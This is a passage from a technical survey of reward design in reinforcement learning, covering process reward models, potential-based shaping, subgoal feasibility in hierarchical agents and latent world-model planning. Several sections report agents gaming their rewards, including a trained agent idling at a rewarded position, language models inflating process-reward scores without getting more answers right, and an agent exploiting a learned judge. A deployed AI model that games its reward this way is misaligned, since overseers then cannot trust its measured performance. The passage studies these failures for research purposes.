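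Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The rewarding position must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to occupy a promising but unrewarding position any number of times. Both conditions hold in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that Ibarz and colleagues used in a 2018 study of learned rewards. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ended the game and any further reward, but the agent kept receiving learned reward while it was at the top of the ladder. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

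A single game doesn't show how common the problem is. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their exact definition, in which the learned reward is a weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict for real systems. Still, the definition describes one way that correctly judging which positions are promising can cause a reward model to fail.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of an attempt, given the task and the steps before it. Developers can use the scores to choose between finished attempts, guide a search, or provide a reward for training. To get one score for the whole attempt, they usually take the sum, average, product or minimum of the step scores.

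Step scores can distinguish useful from useless steps in a successful attempt, whereas an outcome reward reinforces them all equally. Step scores can also provide a signal when all attempts fail. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time and makes eight attempts at a problem, all eight fail 92% of the time. Every outcome reward then equals the group average, so GRPO has no reward signal to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, all attempts failed on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard dataset, and on 82.9% of the problems in a harder dataset. After a full pass of training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

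### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Step rewards are safe in one sense if every policy that maximises them also achieves the best outcome. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition. Let Q_out(h, a) be the best expected outcome after the agent takes action a at a point with history h, and let Q_step(h, a) be the highest expected total of step rewards from there on. The condition is that at every history h,

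{actions that maximise Q_step(h, a)} ⊆ {actions that maximise Q_out(h, a)}

This nearly restates the requirement, but it makes clear that the total of the step rewards matters, not each score on its own. A step with a low score can still be the right one if it leads to high scores later. The totals also don't have to equal the outcome values. If the best action is always at least 0.2 better than any suboptimal one, it is enough for every total to differ from its outcome value by less than 0.1.

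To test the condition, Wu and colleagues built a task in which an agent has to identify a hidden target. Before answering, it can call tools that provide noisy evidence at a cost. The task is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like this policy. Agents rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call behaved more like a short-sighted rule, which picks the tool that most improves the answer right away.

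Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit an action received for later progress, from none (0) to full (1). The agents' choices switched from the short-sighted rule to the best policy between 0.5 and 0.7. From about 0.95 upward, the ordering condition held on all the test histories and the results barely changed. These are small artificial tasks with known probabilities, but they show that learned behaviour can follow the ordering.

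### Potential-based shaping

The standard way to meet the condition is potential-based shaping, the method from Ng's 1999 result, which pays the agent for changes in a score φ, called the potential. Wu and colleagues use a general version in which φ can depend on everything that has happened so far but must be zero at the end of the attempt. With no discounting, this gives

Q_step(h, a) = Q_out(h, a) − φ(h)

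Since φ(h) doesn't depend on the next action, shaping shifts the values of all the available actions equally and leaves their order unchanged.

With a potential of 1 for the top rung of the ladder and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 1 when it reaches the rung, loses 1 when it leaves, and gets nothing for staying. Marklund and colleagues mention a simulated bicycle from 1998 that was rewarded for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal forever. The same method would have helped there, because a matching penalty for moving away would have made the net reward for each lap zero.

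Shaping can even use the value of each position as its potential, although value is the quantity that caused the trouble with learned rewards. Rewarding changes in value, rather than value itself, avoids rewarding the agent for staying in a promising position. The resulting reward, known as the optimal advantage, measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues, who note that this reward preserves the best policies. But when Knox and colleagues used a learned approximation of it, the agents performed poorly in a set of simple environments. The guarantee applies to exact shaping and doesn't necessarily extend to a learned version with errors.

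### Preserving the optimum doesn't guarantee faster learning

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that the theory of shaping can be used to show which rewards are safe but is little help in determining which are useful. The guarantee holds for every potential, including a constant one, which adds nothing, and one that is highest in the far corner of the building, which would initially send the parcel robot the wrong way. Shaping works much like giving the learner an initial guess about the value of each situation, so its benefit depends on how good the guess is.

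Whether shaping helps also depends on how training assigns credit. In its usual form, GRPO gives each attempt a single total reward. With no discounting, the shaping rewards over a complete attempt add up to −φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at the same task. GRPO then subtracts the group average, which removes this constant, so the shaping has no effect. Shaping rewards can help only if training uses them to credit individual steps.

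Li and Shi propose that developers check before training whether the policy's attempts at a task reach different amounts of progress, since a progress reward helps when they do. They tried this check on software repair, where the natural measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes. Of 48 tasks, two thirds had only one failing test, so partial credit was impossible. On the rest, a model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts and never fixed a failing test, so partial credit would always have been zero and added nothing to the outcome reward.

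### Step rewards that sped up training

In theorem proving, by contrast, partial progress was achievable. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, shows how many goals remain open after each proof step. Li and Shi gave a small reward whenever that number fell, in addition to the reward for a finished proof. They trained models on algebra problems and counted the training iterations needed to reach 90% success.

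| Model size | Reward | Iterations to 90% | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Outcome and progress | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome and progress | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only, with a more stable optimiser | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

Progress credit made learning faster and more reliable but didn't raise final success, which averaged between 97% and 100% with either reward in the runs that didn't break down. Repeated runs were essential for this comparison. In an earlier single run, training was 2.4 times as fast with progress credit, but when Li and Shi repeated it with the same settings, training was slower with progress credit than without it.

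Step rewards have also improved final results. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Existing process reward models often gave low scores to useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning the right one from the error message. They also missed silent errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing.

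Qiu and colleagues therefore built DataPRM, a process reward model with 4 billion parameters that can run code to check a step. It gives 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to an error the agent can correct, and 0 to an error the agent can't recover from. They first used it to choose among 16 attempts at each question in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. The chosen attempts were correct 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 29.1% for a mathematical process reward model with 72 billion parameters. The 0.5 score accounted for only about one percentage point, so most of DataPRM's advantage over the general models must have come from elsewhere, such as its training on data-analysis tasks.

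Qiu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on a reward that was half outcome and half average step score. It scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, higher on both than a model trained only on outcomes. With outcomes alone, the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, by which time the model's outputs had become less varied. They also replaced DataPRM's score for the last step with the actual outcome whenever the two disagreed, so the policy couldn't gain reward from a scoring error on its final answer.

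A much smaller model gained even more. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 500-million-parameter model on primary-school maths problems. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long.

| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
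| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct final answers. But on 45 problems examined more closely, only 22% of that model's solutions had logically valid reasoning, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers and 60% for the model with 90% of the weight on steps. The steps-only model's solutions also averaged about six more steps than the reference solutions. The dip at a weight of 10% is odd, and Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. With 1,319 test questions, a gap of more than four points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it could come from variation between training runs.

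### Learned step scores as the only reward

The step reward in that experiment compared calculations with a known solution, so it is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on a process reward model's scores. It answered 31.2% of the same kind of primary-school problems correctly, compared with 71.1% for a model trained on final answers. During training on hard problems, the process reward model's scores rose quickly while correctness stayed almost flat. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave the resulting solutions very low scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results on all six benchmarks were within about three points of those from ordinary training.

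Agrawal and colleagues got better results by using step scores only when every attempt in a group failed, and the final answer in all other cases. They also credited each step with the total of its own score and all later ones, so that a step earned more if it led to good work. The smaller model then got 72.1% of the primary-school problems right. Its largest gain was on a set of competition problems, where it went from 15.1% to 27.7%, though the set has only 83 questions. When they kept the rest of the method but used step scores all the time, performance fell on most of the benchmarks.

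### A truthful penalty that ended learning

Li and Shi also trained a model with 30 billion parameters on Lean proofs using five different reward signals, with three runs each. One signal penalized every proof step that Lean rejected and gave no reward for progress or for finishing. In all three runs with this signal, success fell to almost zero. Every penalized step really was an error, but a model that attempts nothing makes no errors, so attempting nothing was the easiest way to get the best possible score.

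Three signals without a penalty kept success well above zero in every run. One rewarded any valid step, one rewarded reducing the number of open goals, and one rewarded that reduction only in proofs that eventually succeeded. A model can easily exploit the first signal by taking valid steps that lead nowhere, but that signal still trained a better prover than the truthful penalty did. Combining the penalty with credit for progress failed in two runs and reached 100% success in the third. With so few runs, only the pure penalty's failure looks dependable.

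The penalty failed because nothing rewarded the model for proving theorems, not because penalties are bad in general. In another experiment, Li and Shi added a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, to an outcome reward for computer tasks. Such commands fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

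Li and Shi studied an agent that handled customer service for a simulated airline, where it had to work out what customers wanted and follow the airline's policies. They compared hand-written rules with the model's own criticism of its work as ways of spotting its failures. The self-criticism scored 0.63 and the rules 0.23 on a scale that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But the rules worked better as a training reward. Over 20 iterations, average task reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome alone, but fell from 0.01 to 0 with self-criticism. Li and Shi argue that an agent trained on a learned judge ends up exploiting the judge's mistakes. A judge that mostly finds fault may also act like the pure penalty and teach the agent to do as little as possible.

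## Subgoals that must be reachable

Designers can also help an agent that almost never completes its task by splitting a long task into subgoals. For subgoals, the relevant kind of validity is feasibility, meaning that the agent can reach them. Impossible subgoals waste training, and most attempts to discourage them have improved results. But a strict penalty for missed subgoals can make an agent so cautious that it learns more slowly.

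### Two levels that learn together

In a hierarchical agent, an upper level sets subgoals and a lower level tries to reach them. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, describe an agent of this kind. Applied to the parcel robot, it would work like this:

1. The upper level receives the robot's present position and the position of the desk, and outputs a subgoal, such as the doorway.
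2. The lower level receives the present position and the subgoal, and outputs movements. It has at most H movements to get there.
3. When the robot arrives or the lower level runs out of movements, the upper level sets a new subgoal from wherever the robot has ended up.

The lower level gets a reward of −1 for each movement that doesn't reach the subgoal and 0 for the one that does. (In other designs, its reward depends on how close it gets.) The upper level gets −1 for each subgoal that doesn't bring the robot to the desk and 0 for the one that does. So the lower level learns to reach subgoals quickly, and the upper level learns to finish the task with few of them.

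When both levels learn at once, each can spoil the other's training. Suppose the upper level picks the doorway, but the untrained lower level drives into a corner. The upper level may then learn to expect that choosing the doorway leads to the corner, which will be false once the lower level has learned to steer. If the upper level keeps choosing a spot inside a wall, the lower level gets no useful practice.

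Levy and colleagues deal with the first problem by rewriting the upper level's record of the subgoals it chose. If the upper level sent the robot to the doorway and the robot ended up in the corner, they record the corner as the chosen subgoal. A perfect lower level would have reached the corner if sent there, so the record stays correct as the lower level improves. They also relabel some of the lower level's failures as successful trips to wherever the robot ended up, so that the lower level has some successes to learn from.

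### Testing some of the subgoals

The rewritten records cover only places that the robot reached within H movements. For any other subgoal, the upper level's estimate of its value could be too high or too low, and nothing corrects it. If the estimate for a spot inside the wall happens to be high, the upper level will choose that spot. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the optimiser moves to a region that the data don't cover.

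The remedy is subgoal testing. Levy and colleagues tested 30% of subgoals in their experiments. During a test, the lower level follows its current policy exactly, without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If it still misses the subgoal, the upper level gets a penalty of −H, the lowest value its estimates can take.

Levy and colleagues compared occasional testing with two alternatives, using agents with three levels. Without testing, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in time, and their estimates for these subgoals were high. Penalising every miss, including misses during exploration, also did significantly worse than occasional testing. They think the likely reason is that it encouraged overly cautious subgoals, so the agent had to learn longer sequences of them. They report these results as learning curves, without final success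 rates.

The stricter rule goes wrong because a miss during exploration is weak evidence about whether the subgoal is reachable. Outside tests, each level picks 20% of its actions at random and adds noise to the rest. A ten-movement attempt has an 89% chance of including at least one random movement, compared with 36% for a two-movement attempt. Even if the lower level has learned to reach distant and nearby subgoals perfectly, it will miss the distant ones more often, so penalising every miss favours nearby subgoals.

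A test without noise can still penalise a good subgoal that the lower level hasn't learned to reach yet. But the subgoal also appears in rewritten records whenever the robot happens to reach it, and these records usually outnumber the penalties. If nine records give it a value of −3 and one test gives it −10, the average is −3.7. An impossible subgoal gets only penalties, so its estimate falls to −10.

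The ablation shows that a feasibility test can be too strict. But it changed both the number of penalties and the conditions that triggered them, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from noise.

### Ending the episode after a miss

In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use an even stricter method, which ends the whole episode when the agent misses a subgoal, so the upper level loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. They argue that when failures are rewritten as successes, the upper level keeps choosing ineffective subgoals and needs too many of them.

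They acknowledge that their rule can "induce conservatism" and lead the agent to avoid regions where it has failed. To offset this, they add a separate exploration policy that chooses the final goal, the current best subgoal or a rarely visited region, each a third of the time. To give the agent partial credit when it passes a waypoint before failing, they also add a record that treats that waypoint as the subgoal and counts the reward earned up to there.

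The method also makes distant subgoals easier to reach. A planner finds a route on a map of waypoints, and the lower level follows it, so one subgoal can be on the other side of a maze. Where the agent often fails, the planner treats the route as longer:

adjusted length = length × max(1, c × failure rate)

When c is 5, the best value tested, a stretch that ends in failure half the time counts as 2.5 times its real length. The planner prefers a detour but will still go through a narrow passage if there is no other way. A rule that banned unreliable places might close off the only route to the goal.

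Hwang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a maze where a simulated four-legged robot must collect two keys before going to the goal. The full method eventually solved the maze with three subgoals. When they replaced the strict records with ordinary or rewritten ones, the agent failed to learn at all. Removing the exploration policy also worsened performance. They report these results as learning curves, as in the 2017 ablation.

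A harsher penalty helped here, which seems to conflict with what Levy and colleagues found. But the newer agent had a route planner, partial credit and a separate source of exploration, all of which make caution less harmful. The ablation didn't include occasional testing, so it shows that strict execution was better than no penalty in this agent, but not that it was better than a milder penalty.

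### Subgoals with predictable outcomes

A subgoal may be reachable but risky. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, compare a narrow doorway with a nearby hallway junction. The agent could reach either, but it is more likely to succeed with the junction. Their method trains a network to predict where the agent will end up after each subgoal, and penalises the upper level when the prediction is widely spread. The extra reward is

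β × (spread for the previous subgoal − spread for this one)

where spread is the total variance of the predicted end state and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is a form of potential-based shaping, so it is meant to guide learning without changing which policy is best.

Srivastava and Jerath built S3 on an earlier method, HRAC, which keeps subgoals within a fixed number of steps of the agent. They also compared S3 with HIRO, which has no such limit. The table gives average success over five training runs.

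| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Push a block out of the way | 18.6% | 18.0% | 13.4% |
| Walk through a maze | 82.7% | 83.2% | 79.0% |

Only the first task shows a clear difference. In that task, a badly placed block can make success impossible, so avoiding unpredictable outcomes is especially valuable. Srivastava and Jerath didn't test S3 without its penalty, but the comparison with HRAC is close to such a test.

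HIRO's small lead over HRAC on the first task doesn't show that limiting subgoals to nearby places did harm, because the lead rests on one partly successful run. HIRO's average success rate and its standard error were both 5.9%, and when the two are equal across five runs, only one run can have succeeded at all.

### Rejecting imagined targets

An agent can also filter out impossible targets after proposing them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that use generative models to imagine targets while planning. Most such agents accept whatever targets their models produce, and their behaviour can become erratic when they pursue an impossible one. Zhao trained a separate evaluator to estimate whether a target is feasible, so that the agent could reject infeasible ones. This significantly improved the performance of several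 kinds of planning agent.

Zhao distinguishes permanently infeasible targets from temporarily infeasible ones. A spot inside a wall is permanently infeasible for the parcel robot, while a room behind a locked door is infeasible only until somebody unlocks it. An evaluator that ignores the current situation could therefore reject a target that has become useful.

Impossible subgoals can do harm even if the agent never tries to reach them. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021) use subgoals only during training. Their reasoning is that a good first move towards a halfway point is usually a good first move towards the goal. Training therefore pulls the policy's action for a distant goal towards its action for an imagined subgoal. The method looks for the subgoal with the lowest value of

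max(distance from start to subgoal, distance from subgoal to goal)

where both distances are the policy's own estimates.

Suppose a real halfway point is 50 steps from both ends, but the policy wrongly estimates that some impossible body position is only 10 steps from both. The method would choose the impossible position because its estimated distances are shorter. To prevent this, Chane-Sane and colleagues keep the subgoals close to the kinds of states the agent has visited. Without this constraint, the subgoals in a maze test drifted far from sensible halfway points and failed to guide the policy to a solution. The policy learned faster with points halfway along a known route than with the full method's learned subgoals.

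### A motion the robot could not perform

A reference motion resembles a dense series of subgoals because it specifies a pose for every moment of a movement. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to teach a simulated 1.91-metre humanoid robot to lift one leg by rewarding it for following a hand-made motion. The motion respected the limits of every joint, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot, so it would have fallen over.

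None of Bora's seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration got the trained policy to stand on one leg. With a large penalty for falling, the best available policy was to stay close to the reference pose with both feet on the ground. Changing the reward could alter which possible motion scored best, but it couldn't make the reference motion possible.

The repair made the robot lean. Each degree of roll in the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres, so a lean of 20° reduced the offset from 21 centimetres to about 2. When Bora sent the repaired motion straight to the joints, without a learned policy, the foot stayed off the ground throughout.

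Feasibility wasn't enough for learning, however. A policy that had to discover the lean from reward moved the joint only 1° to 3° of the required 20°. Bora therefore recommends feeding the reference motion directly to the joints and having the policy learn corrections to it. The evidence comes from a single simulated robot, but the physical argument is convincing, and checking the balance of each pose before training takes little effort.

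Bora recommends the same kind of check for the thresholds that determine when training moves to a harder stage. One threshold required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the reference motion at half its full height, the foot was in the air for only about 30%. Playing back the reference before training would have revealed the problem.

### How much good subgoals help

Several recent experiments used subgoals from experts, which avoids having to generate them. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 episodes per task. The planner used a learned world model to predict five steps ahead and replanned after every step. With only a picture of the completed task as its target, it succeeded in 30% of episodes. With subgoals five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run of the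 same episode, it succeeded in 76%. The subgoals turned 146 failures into successes and caused no new failures.

Distance mattered even when the planner used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model. Its success fell from 92% with targets five steps ahead to 41% with targets twenty steps ahead. The farther targets could be reached, but they were too far for a planner that looked only five steps ahead and judged each plan by how near it came to the target. Whether a subgoal is feasible therefore depends partly on the lower level that has to reach it.

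*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports an even larger gain on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup or a box and place it elsewhere. A planner given only a picture of the final scene never succeeded. Given one more picture, prepared by hand and showing the arm at the point of grasping, it succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with each object. A hierarchical version that generated its own subgoals succeeded 70% of the time with the cup and 60% with the box.

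Good subgoals help little if the lower level is weak. Octo, another robot-control model, succeeded in only 20% and 10% of trials with the same hand-prepared pictures. In an earlier comparison, Alrasheed and colleagues gave the planner expert subgoals but an untrained world model, and it succeeded in 0.8% of episodes.

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) compared generated subgoals with expert ones. A video model turns a written instruction into a short video of the robot doing the task, and the planner uses frames from the video as subgoals. A separate policy suggests actions, which the planner refines. The table shows success rates in simulation. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten two-stage tabletop tasks. The three planner columns use the same policy suggestions.

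| Task | Policy alone | Planner, final goal only | Planner, generated subgoals | Planner, expert subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, short | 40.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Push-T, medium | 33.3% | 0% | 63.3% | 93.3% |
| Push-T, long | 23.3% | 0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 38.0% | 0% | 60.0% | 88.0% |

Each Push-T figure comes from 30 trials and each LIBERO-10 figure from 50. Even imperfect subgoals helped greatly on the longer tasks, where planning directly for the final goal always failed.

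Liu and colleagues list unreachable subgoals as one possible cause of the gap between generated and expert subgoals, along with blurry images, videos that don't show the task being completed, and bad timing. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much unreachable subgoals alone hurt performance. Timing matters because the planner moves to the next subgoal after a fixed number of steps, even if the robot has fallen behind, so a frame that was reachable when the episode began could come up too early. Filtering out impossible frames might close some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

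### Reachable but useless

A subgoal right next to the parcel robot passes any feasibility test, but reaching it hardly helps deliver the parcel. Suppose the desk is 100 metres away and one missed subgoal ends the trip. If subgoals are 1 metre apart and the robot reaches each with 99% probability, it completes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of trips. If they are 10 metres apart and it reaches each with 95% probability, it completes 0.95^10, or about 60%. A designer who compared only the success rates of individual subgoals would choose the 1-metre spacing, which does worse because the robot must reach ten times as many subgoals.

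An experiment in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* shows a similar pattern. The researchers varied the time between the waypoints on which they trained the upper level, and measured success in the hardest set of mazes:

| Time steps between waypoints | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | 55% | 77% | 78% | 75% |

The closest waypoints gave the worst results. Their being less useful as subgoals may be only part of the reason. An upper level with shorter steps has to chain more predictions to see equally far ahead, and errors can build up along the chain.

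The same researchers also varied how much detail the upper level could use to describe a movement of the robot arm. It failed to produce plans that led to the goal when it could use very little detail. With a lot of detail, its plans were usually sound, but some subgoals required complicated movements that the lower level couldn't find. Describing each movement with four numbers worked best. Limiting the detail made subgoals easier to reach, which helped until the limit also ruled out good plans.

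None of these experiments found that unreachable subgoals worked better than reachable ones. The closest result is the 2017 ablation, but the best agent there also penalised subgoals it couldn't reach. It did better because its test rejected fewer good subgoals. A direct comparison would keep the direction and spacing of the subgoals similar and change only whether the agent could reach them. An unreachable subgoal might still do well in that comparison if it led the agent in the right direction. For example, aiming for a spot slightly beyond the robot's range could bring it closer to the desk than aiming for a reachable spot a metre away, as long as missing the farther spot didn't end the trip.

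## World models that predict well and plan badly

A planner that uses a world model relies on two proxies. The model's predictions stand in for what would happen, and the planner's cost function stands in for how far each predicted outcome is from the goal. Engineers usually test both for accuracy, but making either one more accurate sometimes leads to worse plans, depending on what the test measures.

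### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses a learned world model to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. Developers usually train the model to maximise likelihood, the probability it assigns to what happened next. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this objective does not include reward, and they called the gap between the two aims "objective mismatch".

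"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the likelihood of learned models with the reward a planner earned using them, across 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. This trend weakened on datasets that covered more of the possible situations and disappeared on the broadest ones. A model's accuracy in the situations a good controller encounters was therefore a better guide to reward than its accuracy across all situations.

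In another test, they searched for small changes to one cart model that would lower its reward without lowering its likelihood. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this failure, the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

Their remedy was to give more weight in training to situations near an expert's path, which helped when there was little training data. But this remedy requires knowing a good path in advance, and models trained only on points very close to the path did worse because real runs stray from it.

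There is a theoretical case for accuracy. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on the error in a policy's predicted total reward:

error ≤ √2 · γ · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)² + a term for changes in the policy

In this bound, ε is an upper limit on the model's average prediction error (measured as a KL divergence), R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. If the policy stays the same, a perfect model gives a perfect estimate. If γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is only 0.0001, the first term is about 140. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing even for a model this accurate.

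### Training a model for the decisions it supports

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on ways to reduce the mismatch between training a model to predict and using it to plan. Some methods correct for differences between the training data and the situations the policy encounters. Others train the model and the policy on one shared objective, or run the planner during training and use its bad decisions to adjust the model directly. The most common approach is value equivalence, which requires a model to be right only about things that affect value.

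Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this through the Bellman update, a standard step for estimating how much reward to expect from a situation s:

new value of s = average of [r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a that a policy takes and the next situations s′ that the model predicts, and v is the current value estimate. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value estimates if they give the same update for every policy and value estimate in those sets, even if they differ in everything else.

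Suppose the parcel robot's building has an advertising screen that shows 16 pictures in a fixed but complicated order, and a door that is either open or closed. A small model has room to learn only one of them. Predicting the screen can remove up to 4 bits of uncertainty per step, compared with at most 1 bit for the door. Training for likelihood would therefore favour the screen, but to plan well, the robot needs a model of the door. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that the most likely model in a limited class may not be value equivalent, even if the class contains a model that is.

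A model can leave out fewer details when it must give correct updates for more policies and value estimates. If it must do so for all possible policies and value estimates, only a perfect model qualifies. Value equivalence therefore helps most when the designers know what they will use the model for.

Value-based training also seems to help mainly when the model is too small to learn everything. Grimm and colleagues' method clearly beat likelihood training when they restricted the model's capacity. Wei and colleagues describe another value-based method that reached much the same solutions as likelihood training when the networks were large, and did better only when the networks had fewer layers or received irrelevant inputs. Still, MuZero, a game-playing system that trains its model to predict rewards and values, wasn't given the rules of the games, yet it matched its predecessor AlphaZero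 at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

### How a planner searches in latent space

Many recent world models have no reward to predict. Their users specify the goal with a picture. LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in 2026, is a small model of this kind that several research groups have since studied. With its usual settings, planning works like this:

1. An encoder turns the present camera image and the picture of the goal into latents, each a list of 192 numbers.
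2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, each covering 25 movements, and the model predicts the latent at the end of each sequence.
3. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between that predicted latent and the goal's latent.
4. It keeps the best 30 sequences, draws 300 new ones similar to them, and repeats this for 30 rounds.
5. The robot carries out the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

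During training, the model learns to predict the latent of the next image. An extra loss term keeps the latents spread out, since the encoder could otherwise make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent. Training does not directly make the distance between two latents reflect the effort of getting between the places they represent.

### Better predictions and worse long-range plans

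Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel for TwoRoom, the simulated world with two rooms and a door, and compared his versions with the original released weights. When the goal was 25 steps away, more accurate models reached it more often. His most accurate version succeeded in 94% of trials and the released model in 84%.

This pattern did not hold when the goal was 100 steps away. The table combines the results with Singh's later measurements of how well latent distance ranks pairs of positions by their true distance. An error of 1 means the model is no more accurate than a prediction that nothing moves.

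| Model | One-step error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, third run | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Early version, first run | not measured | 0.846 | 66% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released by the original authors | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% |

Singh describes long-range success as inversely related to accuracy. That is roughly right, since the least accurate model did best by a wide margin, but the most accurate model still beat the released one. The models rank in the same order by success as they do in the correlation column. However, the last two models have almost the same correlation and reached 13 and 7 goals out of 50, so the main contrast is between two models with useful latent distances and two without.

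Singh and the original authors also trained the two groups differently. The early versions received only one action in five, which limited how well they could predict. Each model comes from a single training run, so the table can't show whether better prediction itself made the distances less useful.

Latent distance probably limited the corrected version more than prediction error did. The model's error when predicting 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner planned at most 25 steps ahead. Latent distance averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 19.7 at 40 to 60 units and 20.7 at 100 to 120, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner far from the goal can therefore lower its cost by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failed trials, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. Latent distance works well only over short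 ranges, which may be part of why expert subgoals help such planners so much.

### Three costs for the same model

Singh then kept the corrected model fixed and changed only the cost. One replacement used a linear formula to read the agent's position from each latent and measured the straight-line distance between positions. The other was a small network that estimated the number of steps between two images. It was trained on pairs of frames from recorded runs, without any position data.

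| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost of crossing the wall, compared with an equal distance within a room | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | about 0.44 | 4% lower | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | the same | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 0.82 | 24% higher | 98% |

The estimate of steps matched straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded distance did, but it gave the best plans. The wall may explain why. If two points lie 20 units apart on opposite sides of it and the only door is 60 units along, the walk between them is about 122 units. A planner needs a measure of reachability, the effort of getting from one point to the other, which straight-line distance can understate. The estimate of steps was probably a better measure of reachability, though Singh didn't compare either measure with the length of the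 route through the door.

Both replacements improved on latent distance by far more than chance could explain. Decoded distance, for example, succeeded in 31 trials where latent distance failed, and the reverse never happened. The difference between the two replacements, 49 successes against 44, is much less certain. An exact paired test would give a p-value between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on how the failures overlap. All of these results come from one simple environment, with 50 trials per comparison and a single training run per model.

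The wall also can't explain why latent distance did so badly with this model. In the reproduction, Singh matched 110 pairs of trials by distance, each with one goal in the same room and one across the wall. An early version reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% across the wall. The corrected model reached 15% and 21%, so there was no sign that crossing the wall was harder. The flattening of latent distance seems a better explanation for the corrected model's failures. The wall may account for the small gap between the other two costs.

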